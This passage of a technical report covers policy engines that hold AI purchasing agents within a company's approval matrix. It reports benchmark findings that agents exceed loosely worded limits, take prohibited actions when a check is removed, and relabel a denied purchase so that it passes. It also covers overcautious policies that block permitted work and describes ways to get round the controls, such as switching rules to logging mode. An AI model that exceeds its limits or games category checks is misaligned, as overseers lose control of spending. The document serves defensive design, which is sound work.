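Here *π* is a plan, *A(π)* is the set of permissions it needs, and *G* is the set that the grant provides. The agent asks for more authority only if no adequate plan fits within *G*. This is a good rule when the goal is clear, because it stops the agent from asking for access it doesn't need. But whether a plan for the Acme renewal is adequate depends on what the manager meant. An agent that picks the meaning to fit the grant will always buy 40 seats. The agent has to establish what the manager meant before it looks for a plan within the grant.

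### When the goal is clear but the request is still wrong

The Acme instruction fails because its goal is unclear. A request can also go wrong when the employee's goal is clear, because someone still has to classify the purchase.

The renewal is an example. The agent could enter it as a new contract worth $4,800 and place the order alone. It could also enter it as an amendment that extends the old contract, but the clean table values an amendment at the contract's new total. That total would be $9,600 for the two years, so the order would need a manager's approval.

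Contracts that involve no money are harder to classify because there is no amount to help identify which row applies. The University of Waterloo lists data-sharing agreements twice in its register. A research manager may sign them as research agreements, and a technology transfer manager may sign them as intellectual property agreements. If the data comes from an administrative department, the agreement seems to belong in a third table, which requires signatures from both a vice-president or similar officer and a department head. An agent that classifies such an agreement as research would require only one signature.

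Sometimes nobody knows the amount when the company signs. Acme's terms might require customers to cover, without limit, any losses that Acme suffers because a user uploads someone else's pictures. The price is $4,800, but the clean table counts the most that the company could have to pay, and an uncapped indemnity has no maximum. Read literally, the table would block every supplier whose terms contain such a clause. Leaving indemnities out of the total would be more practical, but it would leave out what may be the largest risk in the contract. The company could instead record the price and the maximum liability separately, and have a lawyer enter the maximum liability once for each supplier's standard terms.

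An agent may also commit the company without using any purchasing tool. Suppose it emails Acme about the three-year discount, and Acme's representative offers $110 per seat. The agent replies, "That works for us, please set it up." The engine hasn't checked anything because the agent hasn't created an order, but the company may now have an $18,150 contract if Acme reasonably believed that the agent had the authority to agree to one.

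Scanning outgoing emails for acceptances is unreliable, because that reply contains neither "accept" nor a price. *PolicyGuard* (2026) finds a similar weakness in an earlier system, whose formal rules for an airline agent searched messages for listed keywords and could miss a paraphrase. Having a person approve any message that does more than ask for prices is safer, but it slows down negotiation, one of the more useful things an agent could do.

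### Open texture

Some rules are unclear even when the agent fully understands the purchase. Waterloo forbids people from signing where conflicts of interest exist or "could be seen to exist". The rule plainly applies to a signer who owns half of the supplier, and software could find that stake in a register of declared interests. It is much less clear whether the rule applies to someone who left a job at the supplier six years ago, or whose neighbour runs it. This is a judgment clause because the answer depends on what an outsider would reasonably think.

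The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why better drafting can't remove this problem entirely. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of rules. Drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, they may not have had to weigh quiet in the park against children's enjoyment until someone brought a toy car.

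Delegating to an agent makes the conflict-of-interest rule harder to apply. Waterloo relies on signers to notice a possible conflict and tell their supervisor. When an agent orders under a director's grant, the director may never see the supplier's name, and the agent that does see it has no information about who the director's neighbours are.

Another open term is "exceptional circumstances", in which Waterloo's Food Services department may order food without a formal contract, using a purchase order that contains the university's own terms. A broken freezer surely counts, but a contract that lapsed because someone forgot to renew it probably doesn't.

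A programmer might replace the phrase with a test that software can apply, such as "no contract is in force and the kitchen needs the food within 48 hours". Both cases pass that test. Staff could also create an exception whenever they liked by waiting until two days before they needed the food. Hart recognized that fixing a term's meaning in advance brings certainty but also decides cases nobody has thought about yet. That may be acceptable for $300 of vegetables, but a person should look at the reason for a $150,000 order, which one Food Services director could sign.

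### Agents that classify their own requests

An agent that fills in the category and amount is in effect judging its own request, because those two fields determine which rule applies. If the grant covers only services, a request for a $4,500 projector would be denied, but the same purchase entered as "presentation services" would pass. After a denial for equipment, an agent may try "services" without any dishonest intent, treating the change as a reasonable correction, like fixing a badly formatted date.

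The obvious remedy is to take these fields from a system of record. The agent would supply only the Acme contract number, and the enforcement point would look up the contract's category and price per seat. For a new purchase, the purchasing department would have to categorize each product in advance. Categorizing vendors wouldn't be enough, since Acme sells both software and training.

Records can establish facts, but not what the company wants. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that helps an agent choose within its grant from authority to widen the grant. In their example, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the contact who may receive a report. If a retrieved document then contains a request to copy in Bob, that request doesn't authorize the agent to do so. Likewise, Acme's account list can prove that 55 people use the tool, but neither the list nor a reminder from Acme that 15 seats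 are "due" can prove that anyone has decided to pay for all 55.

A second model could compare the order with the conversation and block it if the two don't match. The evidence for this is mixed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such guardrails block an unauthorized action and allow the same action when someone has authorized it. Many of the blocks resulted from failed reviews, not correct denials. A second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected valid authorizations.

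A second model seems to do better when it follows a known procedure. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned customer-service policies for a simulated airline, retailer and telecoms company into graphs of steps. After each customer message, a verifier worked out which steps remained and told the agent how to continue. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average share of tasks completed on all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. In telecoms, where the procedures are the most structured, it rose from 19% to 61%. Repeated success matters because agents that sometimes finish a task can be much less reliable over several tries, as the earlier benchmark τ-bench showed, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. A verifier like this could make sure that the agent obtains two quotations before ordering, but it would have no procedure for working out what "sort out"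 means.

Another option is to apply the stricter row whenever there is doubt. This works well for questions of classification. If a renewal might be an amendment, the company can treat it as one, and a manager spends two minutes approving $9,600. It works badly for an unclear goal, because almost any vague instruction has some expensive interpretation. The finance director and the general counsel would have to consider a $60,000 plan that the marketing manager never wanted, and their approval would authorize the plan without correcting the misunderstanding.

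### Asking the user or escalating

It is easier for the agent to ask the marketing manager, "Which Acme contract, how many people, and for how long?" The answer clarifies the request but gives the agent no additional authority. If the manager replies, "All 55, for three years, and the director is fine with it," the agent knows what to order, but the order costs $18,150, so a director still has to approve it in the approval system.

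Escalation has the opposite weakness, because a director can authorize the order but may not know what the manager meant. *Toward a Science of Intent* therefore recommends that an agent ask when the meaning is unclear and escalate when it lacks permission. The Acme order may need both, and the agent should ask the manager first so that the director doesn't approve the wrong thing. The approval request should also show the manager's original words next to the order.

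The enforcement point can ask the manager to confirm an order without relying on the agent's account of what it is doing. Before the order goes through, it could show the manager "Acme design tool, 40 seats, one year from April 1, $4,800. 15 current users will lose access." Most people would notice that mistake. But managers who have to confirm every order will soon stop reading, so the company would want to ask only when the instruction left a real choice.

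*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a similar system, which authorizes the operations that a user's task implies and opens a permission dialog for everything else. To avoid unnecessary dialogs, it advises the agent to replace indirect references with specific ones before submitting the task. The evaluation used tasks from an existing benchmark with cleaned-up descriptions, so it is a weak test of instructions as vague as the manager's.

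### How often agents notice the gap

All these uses of questions depend on someone noticing that there is something to ask. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents do.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks for *AM-Bench*. One version gave full instructions, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tool calls, for 20,160 runs in total. Full success fell to 28% when the context was ambiguous and 19% when it was missing. The results for goals and limits are more relevant to a delegation-of-authority matrix.

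| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was unclear, agents usually left the task unfinished, which a user will notice. Unclear limits led them to finish the task but break the rules, and a user may miss that. The result in the last row is partly due to the study's design, since an agent can hardly follow a rule it was never given. The result for ambiguous limits is more worrying, because the agents were given a loosely worded rule and still broke it more than half the time.

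Agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of the unclear runs in three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered the questions during the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results under full instructions. By this estimate, the rate of full success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 33.7% to 36.8% when limits were ambiguous, because the agents rarely asked about limits.

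Ambiguity about the object of an action may be especially harmful. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents that maintain software systems 69 tasks, each worded in 32 ways. They varied the clarity of the action, the object and the environment, the attributes that an access decision needs. The agents acted on the wrong object or went too far in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the model and harness, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

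When agents acted on wording that named a unique object, they did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more often when the object was unclear, presumably because "which one?" is an easy question to form, but a vague purpose did not increase questions as consistently. By analogy, an agent told to "sort out the Acme contract" might ask which contract is meant but guess what "sort out" means.

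These agents ran on small or older models, and deleting a software branch isn't much like renewing a contract. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to purchasing. Each of its 516 tasks, set in nine simulated apps, required the agent to clarify something, report that the request was impossible or get confirmation. A simulated user answered questions. In one task, the user's brother has asked for some items from Amazon and sent money for them, but the amount doesn't match the total price. An agent that asks about the difference learns that the brother forgot to mention an item.

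The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, and on 78.1% when it received all the missing information in advance, so most of its failures came from the conversation rather than from operating the apps. Some agents never noticed that information was missing. Others noticed but invented an answer or asked too vague a question. Some got a good answer and then forgot an earlier requirement.

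Training can help agents decide when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. That is a large improvement on an agent that rarely asks, but it still gets about one decision in six wrong.

### Agents that check written policies themselves

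*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) comes close to testing whether a model can read the matrix and apply it without a policy engine. It placed 12 models in simulated companies and removed one enforcement check from each company's systems, so that a prohibited action would succeed unless the agent held back. Each task came in a prohibited version and a permitted one. In one pair, a supervisor with a standing limit of 100,000 asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400, but a notice lowers the limit to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the prohibited version and takes effect later in the permitted one.

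| Model | Avoided the prohibited action | Completed the permitted task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% |

The best models are now quite good at finding the right limit and applying it, but they still make a few mistakes that a policy engine wouldn't. GPT-6 Astra also left about one in six permitted tasks unfinished.

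A follow-up with six models removed the records that would have shown whether an action was permitted. Agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly showed that they lacked permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 cases. Most of these tasks required a complete count, and part of the count was missing. In one, agents needed to know how many people's records the company had already sent abroad, and they went ahead in 72% of runs. Without the four tasks, the gap shrank to 1.8 percentage points and was no longer statistically clear. Zhao and Lin looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, but it is plausible. A ledger with missing entries can look complete while understating spending, so an agent that checks its own monthly cap might go ahead when it should stop.

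### Putting a number on doubt

Deciding when to ask seems to call for a measure of how sure the agent is. The probabilistic delegation envelope in *Toward a Science of Intent* provides one. In slightly simplified notation:

`D = { a : Pr(meaning ∧ evidence ∧ method ∧ authority) ≥ α(R(a)) }`

An action *a* is inside the envelope *D* if the probability that four conditions all hold is at least *α*: the agent understands the task, relies on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and has the authority to act. The threshold *α* depends on the action's severity, *R(a)*, and never falls as severity rises.

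Suppose the agent is considering the $4,800 order and the company requires a probability of 0.95. The figures are invented.

| | Meaning | Evidence | Method | Authority | All four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 | Ask |
| After the manager confirms 40 seats | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Place the order |

Multiplying the four figures assumes that the errors are unrelated. If they are related, the second result could be anywhere from 0.95 to 0.98, which still passes. Doubts also add up, so an agent that is 99% sure of each condition may be only 96% sure that all four hold.

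The framework doesn't specify the threshold, but a company could derive one from costs. If asking costs *c* and a wrong order costs *L*, the agent should act alone only when its expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, is no more than *c*. The threshold is then:

`α = 1 − c / L`

Suppose a question takes $10 of someone's time. If the company can cancel a wrong order for $200, the threshold is 0.95. It rises to about 0.998 for a $4,800 order that Acme won't refund, and to about 0.9998 for a $60,000 plan.

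It's hard to see where probabilities that precise would come from. The agent could report its own confidence, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The company could have the model interpret the instruction ten times and count how often it reaches the same answer, but that measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the model can repeat the same mistake.

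Past orders are a better source, if requesters reliably report mistakes. About 60 similar orders without a mistake would support a threshold of 0.95 with 95% confidence. A threshold of 0.998 would require about 1,400 such orders. The $60,000 software plan would require about 18,000, which is more renewals of that size than any company makes. *Toward a Science of Intent* reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that such estimates could be badly calibrated or open to gaming.

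The envelope is therefore most useful for deciding when to ask about small, frequent orders. It shouldn't replace the limits, because software can check whether an order exceeds $5,000 without estimating a probability. If the engine still enforces the grant, a badly estimated probability leads at worst to an unwanted order within the agent's limits.

### Fixed limits and judgment

One response to ambiguity is to keep authority out of natural language altogether. Blackburn and colleagues' protocol records a grant as structured data that names the person who gave it, the version of the company's rules, the approved vendors, the limits and the currency. Later messages to the agent don't change that record. Huang and colleagues' results support this approach, since compliance fell by more than half when the limits were loosely worded. The limits can still disappear, though, when the system turns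 the grant into a broad OAuth scope.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that for current models, this zone includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. When one agent delegates to another, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because no agent questions it. They want agents to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. They also point out that senior people often leave things out because they overestimate what a junior colleague knows, and that a model trained to please may be reluctant to object. Their argument draws on studies of human organizations and wasn't tested on agents, but it fits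 the experiments in which agents guessed instead of asking.

The two positions are compatible if the agent may use its judgment to stop, ask or escalate, but never to exceed a limit. Needlessly questioning an order then wastes a few minutes, and the engine still checks any order the agent wrongly accepts. Hart's hard cases go to a named office, which can decide them and record the reason.

Too much doubt is also a problem, because an agent that stops at every unclear word is of little use. But caution doesn't have to block much permitted work. In tests by Zhao and Lin, Gemini 4 was almost as safe as GPT-6 Astra and left far fewer permitted tasks unfinished.

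In the Acme renewal, the agent would ask its one question and learn that the marketing manager wants all 55 seats for a year. The enforcement point would calculate a total of $6,600 from the contract record. The order would then go to another manager or a director, because the marketing manager can't approve their own request.

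## Testing the policy against the matrix and controlling changes to it

A programmer can write the purchasing agent's few rules by hand. Encoding a full matrix with all its prose conditions takes much longer, and companies can now have a language model draft the code. Either way, the company has to check that the rules match the matrix and then make sure nobody quietly changes them.

### How language models draft policy code

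AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that lets customers describe a rule in English and converts it to Cedar. A newer version produces Dogwood rules from a whole policy document. AWS describes four steps:

1. The software splits the document into single rules, because one sentence often contains two.
2. It sets aside any rule that the policy engine could not enforce.
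3. A language model translates the remaining rules, using the names and inputs of the agent's tools.
4. A validator checks that each draft is well formed and refers only to tools and fields that exist. If a draft fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

In one example, a bank requires any refund above $500 to have a supervisor's approval from the last 30 minutes. The tool turns this into a rule that prohibits such refunds unless a supervisor has recently approved the same charge. It sets aside an instruction to exercise sound professional judgment. It also sets aside a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because Dogwood has no calendar. Setting a rule aside is better than forcing it into code that passes validation but enforces something else. The company still has to assign each of these rules to a person or another system so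 that none is dropped by accident.

Finance staff can enter limits directly from a clean table of amounts, so a language model is more useful for the conditions that accompany the table, such as when a purchase needs two quotations.

A validator can't check whether a draft policy has the intended meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier. A rule that opens the patient's whole record would be wrong but still well formed. In earlier work, the researchers planted such errors in correct policies, and structural tests caught only 9.2% of them.

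Their new system translates each drafted rule back into English, and a separate model call checks whether the original sentence supports the translation. Of 714 sentences, the check sent about 75 to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 that the system got wrong. A finance director could do a similar check by reading each rule in plain English next to its row in the matrix.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a Rego draft as correct only if it compiles, passes a style check, allows the requests it should allow and denies the ones it should deny. This is a sensible minimum, but tests of machine-drafted policies don't always cover both kinds of request.

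### A drafted policy that blocked every write

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Gemini 3 Pro to draft Cedar rules from the 88-rule medical policy that Hong and colleagues had partly coded by hand. Two critics checked the drafts. The "hard" critic was ordinary software that looked for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules with no effect. The "soft" critic was a smaller language model that judged whether a draft matched the original text. Feedback from both critics went back to Gemini for another attempt.

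Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of a medical records agent through the finished policy. They had also added rules that Claude Opus 4.7 copied from Hong and colleagues' code, so not every block came from the written policy.

| Tasks and tools | Runs blocked | Runs that attempted a write | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, raw | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Original, typed | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
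| Original, typed with guardrails | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial, raw | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial, typed | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial, typed with guardrails | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

The rows with guardrails support the main claim that the drafted policy covers more of the written rules than the 23 hand-coded checks did. Every run in those rows had already passed the hand-coded checks, but Cedar still blocked most of these runs.

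The figures don't show that the policy permits what it should. The original tasks are ordinary clinical work, and with raw tools the policy blocked all 89 runs that attempted to change a record, as a single rule forbidding every change would have done. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get the user's confirmation before a change. The recorded runs weren't designed for this policy, so they probably lacked both steps. The blocks may therefore be correct, but they don't show that the policy would allow a confirmed order.

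With typed tools, the policy also blocked 94 runs that attempted no change, although the paper describes such runs as impossible to block. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to turn the protection off when policies are too narrow. A company that counted only blocked orders would give a perfect score to a policy that sent every order to the board, including routine office supplies.

### Approving the target before the code

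*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of error by fixing what the policy must allow and deny before a model writes the policy. A model first breaks the written requirements into small pieces, each expressing one condition in Cedar. A person or another model reviews each piece next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it. The software then combines the approved pieces into floors, which are sets of requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which are the most it may allow.

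For the clean table, one floor would contain every order of up to $50,000 with a valid approval from a director. The ceiling would contain only the orders that at least one row allows. If a draft let a director approve $60,000, it would break the ceiling, and the model would receive an example of an order that the draft wrongly allows and an instruction to tighten the rule. If the draft stopped directors at $40,000, it would break the floor, and the model would be told to loosen the rule. The model can't change the floors and ceilings to make its draft pass.

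When given ready-made targets, the system produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in a benchmark by the same researchers. A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy hidden from the system. The system's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

The failures are the most useful result for a company with a matrix. Of the 200 runs, 22 failed, including three that didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy met its approved target, but the target was wrong. Sixteen of those targets had a floor that included requests the correct policy denies, so the mistakes mostly gave too much access. The written requirements were clearer than real ones because a model had generated them from structured specifications.

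Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that they certify a policy against the approved target rather than what the organization intended. They haven't yet tested how well people review the pieces. A finance director who approves forty pieces in ten minutes may approve a wrong one, and the proof will then show only that the policy matches a target containing that mistake.

### Four properties of the illustrative matrix

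A company can also check its rules against general properties that any sound matrix should have. The example rules for service contracts lack two of the four properties below.

| Property | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every amount has an approver | Try each requester at each limit | Fails above $50,000 if the finance director or general counsel is the requester |
| Nobody approves their own request | Analyse the Cedar rules | Fails if an approval reaches the order without going through the `approve` action |
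| A higher office never has less authority in the same row | Compare the limits | Holds |
| An edit changes only what was meant | Compare the old and new rules | Depends on the edit |

The first check only has to test one cent, each limit and the amount one cent above each limit, because the rules compare an order's total with fixed limits and the result can't change anywhere else. When a marketing manager is the requester, every amount up to $250,000 has an approver, and larger orders go to the board. But nobody can approve a $62,000 consultancy requested by the finance director, who can't approve their own request, because no other office has a high enough limit. Nobody can approve the same request from the general counsel either, because contracts of that size need the general counsel's agreement.

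Nobody would notice this gap by reading the table, because none of its rows mentions the requester. The board has to decide how to fix it, and could either approve these orders itself or name the chief executive as a substitute.

The second failure is in the code. The test order is a $9,600 subscription from an approved vendor, with the same director as requester and approver. The engine should deny `execute` but allows it. The policy checks for self-approval only when someone records an approval, and the rule for placing the order checks only the approver's limit. A script that imports approvals from an old system could therefore bypass the self-approval check by writing the director's name straight into the order.

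An obvious repair is to forbid any order whose approver is also its requester. That passes the test, but it also blocks a $4,800 order that the requester has needlessly approved, even though the agent could have placed it alone. It is better to correct the permission itself:

```
@id("approved-by-office")
permit (principal, action == Action::"execute", resource)
when {
  resource has requester &&
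  resource has approver &&
  resource.approver != resource.requester &&
  resource.totalCents > 0 &&
  (
    resource.totalCents <= resource.approver.office.aloneCents ||
    (
      resource has secondApprover &&
      resource.secondApprover != resource.requester &&
      resource.secondApprover.office == Office::"general-counsel" &&
      resource.totalCents <= resource.approver.office.jointCents
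    )
  )
};
```

The engine now denies `execute` for the $9,600 order but still allows `propose`, so the order goes to another approver. The $4,800 order goes through as before.

The third property holds today, but a routine change could break it. Suppose the board raises the directors' limit from $50,000 to $60,000 and nobody changes the finance director's limit. A director could then approve a $55,000 contract alone, while the finance director would need the general counsel's agreement. To catch this, the test needs a ranking of the offices. The ranking should leave out the general counsel, because that office only adds its agreement to someone else's approval.

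### What automated analysis can prove

Tests check particular orders, whereas Cedar's analysis tools consider every request that the schema allows. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that the software translates the rules into logical formulas, which a solver then checks. AWS has proved that the translation is correct. If the analysis finds that a property holds, no request can break it. A reported failure means that at least one possible request breaks the property, though the company may never receive such a request.

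The tools compare two versions of a policy and report whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each version allows something the other denies). This catches edits that are easy to misread. In an example from AWS, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the tool reports the new version as more permissive.

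The comparison can also test the second property. An engineer copies the rules and adds a prohibition on self-approved orders above the agent's own limit. If the two versions are equivalent, the original rules already blocked all such orders. The unrepaired rules would fail this test, because the copy would be less permissive.

A similar method tests the fourth property. If the board lowers its own threshold from $250,000 to $200,000, the edit should affect only orders between those amounts. To check this, the engineer temporarily forbids exactly those orders in both the old and new rules. If the two versions are then equivalent, the edit changed nothing else.

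The other two properties depend on the limits in the table of offices, which Cedar's analysis doesn't read. The analysis covers every value a limit could have, so it can prove that the policy never permits self-approval, but not that a director's limit is $50,000. The company needs ordinary tests to check the limits.

No analysis can show that the rules match what the board meant. If the board resolved to give directors authority up to $15,000 and someone entered $50,000, all four properties would still hold. A person has to compare the figures with the resolution.

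### Replaying past approvals

Past orders are a good source of cases that nobody thought to test. A policy engine gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request and facts, so a company can run old orders through new rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) relies on this property to replay a similar check over stored runs exactly as it ran live. For the purchasing agent, the replay has four steps:

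1. Export a year of service orders, with their totals, requesters and approvals.
2. Reconstruct the facts on each order's date, including the office-holders, their limits and the vendor's status.
3. Have finance staff mark which orders the matrix permitted, without seeing the engine's answers.
4. Send each order to the engine as if the agent had proposed it, and compare.

The finance staff's marks matter because the old decisions may be wrong. If managers have for years approved $12,000 contracts that exceed their limit, the policy will refuse those contracts in the replay. The refusals will be unexpected but correct under the matrix. The board can then raise the limit or stop the practice.

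Suppose the company replays 2,000 orders, with these invented results.

| | Matrix permits | Matrix forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Engine allows | 1,880 | 6 |
| Engine denies | 34 | 80 |

The engine is right 98% of the time, but it wrongly allows 6 of the 86 forbidden orders, or 7%. It wrongly refuses 34 of the 1,914 permitted orders, or 1.8%. The company should report these two error rates separately, as *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) does for checks on agents' tool calls, because the large number of permitted orders makes the overall rate look good even when the engine often allows forbidden ones.

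The causes suggest different repairs.

| Orders | Should be | Engine | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 contracts approved by a deputy | Allow | Deny | The directory didn't show who was acting director | Add dated entries for deputies |
| 13 contracts above $50,000 | Allow | Deny | The general counsel had agreed by email | Record all approvals in the approval system |
| 4 amendments | Deny | Allow | The purchasing system sent the added amount, not the new total | Calculate the total at the enforcement point |
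| 2 orders from suspended vendors | Deny | Allow | The replay used today's vendor list, and both vendors are back on it | Use the list from the order's date |

In this example, none of the errors comes from the Cedar rules. Analysing the rules would have found none of them.

Yu and colleagues looked for rules that block legitimate work by running their compiled rules over recordings of an agent that had worked without them. One rule refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent had completed its task properly. Their method flags a rule only when it refuses at least 90% of such calls, so it passed another that refused five out of six. A company with a few dozen refusals can read them all instead of relying on a threshold.

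A replay is a weaker test for wrong permissions, because a year of human purchases contains few forbidden orders. Even if the repaired engine denied all 86, the true rate of wrong permissions could still be as high as about 3.4%, at 95% confidence. The company should therefore add forbidden orders of its own. The best ones are near misses, with the right tool and an approved vendor but a total one cent over the limit. Every violation in the *AgentPolicyForge* tests likewise uses a permitted tool. Past orders also come from people, so they don't test how the engine handles five orders in a minute or a refused request retried in new words.

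### Running the rules without enforcing them

After the replay, the company can run the rules on live requests and record the decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two ways to do this. A customer can put one new rule in logging mode while the others stay in force, or put the whole engine in logging mode. In the second case, the engine blocks nothing, so people must keep approving the agent's orders during the trial.

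For a single rule, the service counts how often the rule would have changed a decision. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. That is true of a rule that the company adds, but a zero count can mislead when a new rule replaces an old one. For example, the corrected permission for approved orders would show no changes in logging mode, because the old permission would still allow every self-approved order. The difference would appear only once someone removed the old rule. The company can find it before then by replaying the logged requests through the complete new set of rules. The same replay covers edits made up of several rules, since AWS evaluates each logged rule separately.

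The trial should last long enough to include unusual periods, which for purchasing means at least one month-end and ideally the end of the budget year. The company can then enforce the rules for one department with a low limit, and extend them once people have stopped finding wrong refusals.

### Who can change the rules

Once someone edits a rule, the company can no longer rely on the rule's earlier test results. The engine's answer also depends on more than the policy code.

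| What someone changes | What they gain |
|---|---|
| The table of limits | A director's limit rises from $50,000 to $250,000 |
| The staff directory | A manager becomes the finance director for an afternoon |
| The vendor list | A friend's new company becomes an approved vendor |
| The spending ledger | Earlier orders disappear from the totals |
| The engine's mode | The gateway stops enforcing any of the rules |

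A rule's mode is easy to overlook. In AWS's service, one command moves an active rule back to logging mode, where it stays on the list of policies but no longer blocks anything. AWS's *CreatePolicy* rejects a new rule by default if the analyser finds a problem, but whoever creates the rule can bypass this check by choosing to ignore all findings. Only a few people, and no agents, should have permission to do either. A coding agent that maintains the company's software may well have access to the files that contain the rules, so someone has to check its permissions.

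Four safeguards are common candidates.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve every edit | Stops one person from raising their own limit | Two people acting together, or a second who doesn't understand the edit |
| Each version of the limits cites a board resolution | Exposes limits that the board never set | The directory and vendor list, which change without resolutions |
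| Editors cannot alter the logs | Lets an auditor find the edit later | Money that has already left |
| Emergency overrides expire | Stops temporary authority from becoming permanent | Misuse before the deadline |

Dual approval is the most effective control because it works before any money moves and can cover everything in the first table. It also takes the most time, particularly for the vendor list, which may change every day. A company could save time by requiring two people to increase authority but letting one person reduce it, so that suspending an agent at midnight doesn't have to wait for a colleague. For changes to the code, Cedar's analysis can show whether the new version is less permissive or equivalent, in which case one person is enough. Any other edit needs two. The second person should see the result of the analysis and a few orders that the edit would newly allow, since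 these are easier to judge than code.

Linking versions to resolutions works well for the limits. The enforcement point can reject any table of limits that the company secretary has not signed, and the secretary signs only after checking the figures against the minutes. AWS's description field for recording why a rule exists is free text, so an editor could cite a resolution that was never passed. Vatsa and colleagues' system keeps a more useful record, linking each sentence of the requirements to the pieces and rules that came from it. When someone corrects a sentence, only the pieces that depend on it go back for review, and the software checks the new policy against the whole updated target.

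A log helps only if auditors can trust it. InfoQ (2026) notes that rules that depend on an agent's history need reliable timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and an audit of edits needs them too. The log should record each decision with the version of the rules and limits used to make it. It should be in a system that the policy's editors can't administer, and someone outside finance should read it regularly.

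Emergencies justify some loosening, provided it ends by itself. Suppose a pipe bursts on Sunday, March 14, 2027, and two authorized people let the agent order repairs of up to $20,000 until Monday morning:

```
@id("burst-pipe-override")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"agent-51c9",
  action == Action::"execute",
  resource
)
when {
  context.now < datetime("2027-03-15T09:00:00Z") &&
  resource.totalCents > 0 &&
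  resource.totalCents <= 2000000
};
```

The rule expires at 9 a.m. on Monday, even if no one deletes it. Until then, prohibitions still override it, so the agent can't use a suspended vendor. However, the rule allows any number of $20,000 orders before the deadline, so the ledger needs a temporary cap on their total.

Human resources staff maintain the staff directory for payroll and holidays, and may not realize that changing a job title in it can now authorize a $250,000 contract. When the holder of an office with a high limit changes, someone outside human resources should also have to approve the change, and the previous holder should receive a notice.

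### One executive directing many agents

These controls can keep a chief executive who works through agents within the limit the matrix sets for that office. The executive can't get around the limit by instructing a different agent, and can't change it alone.

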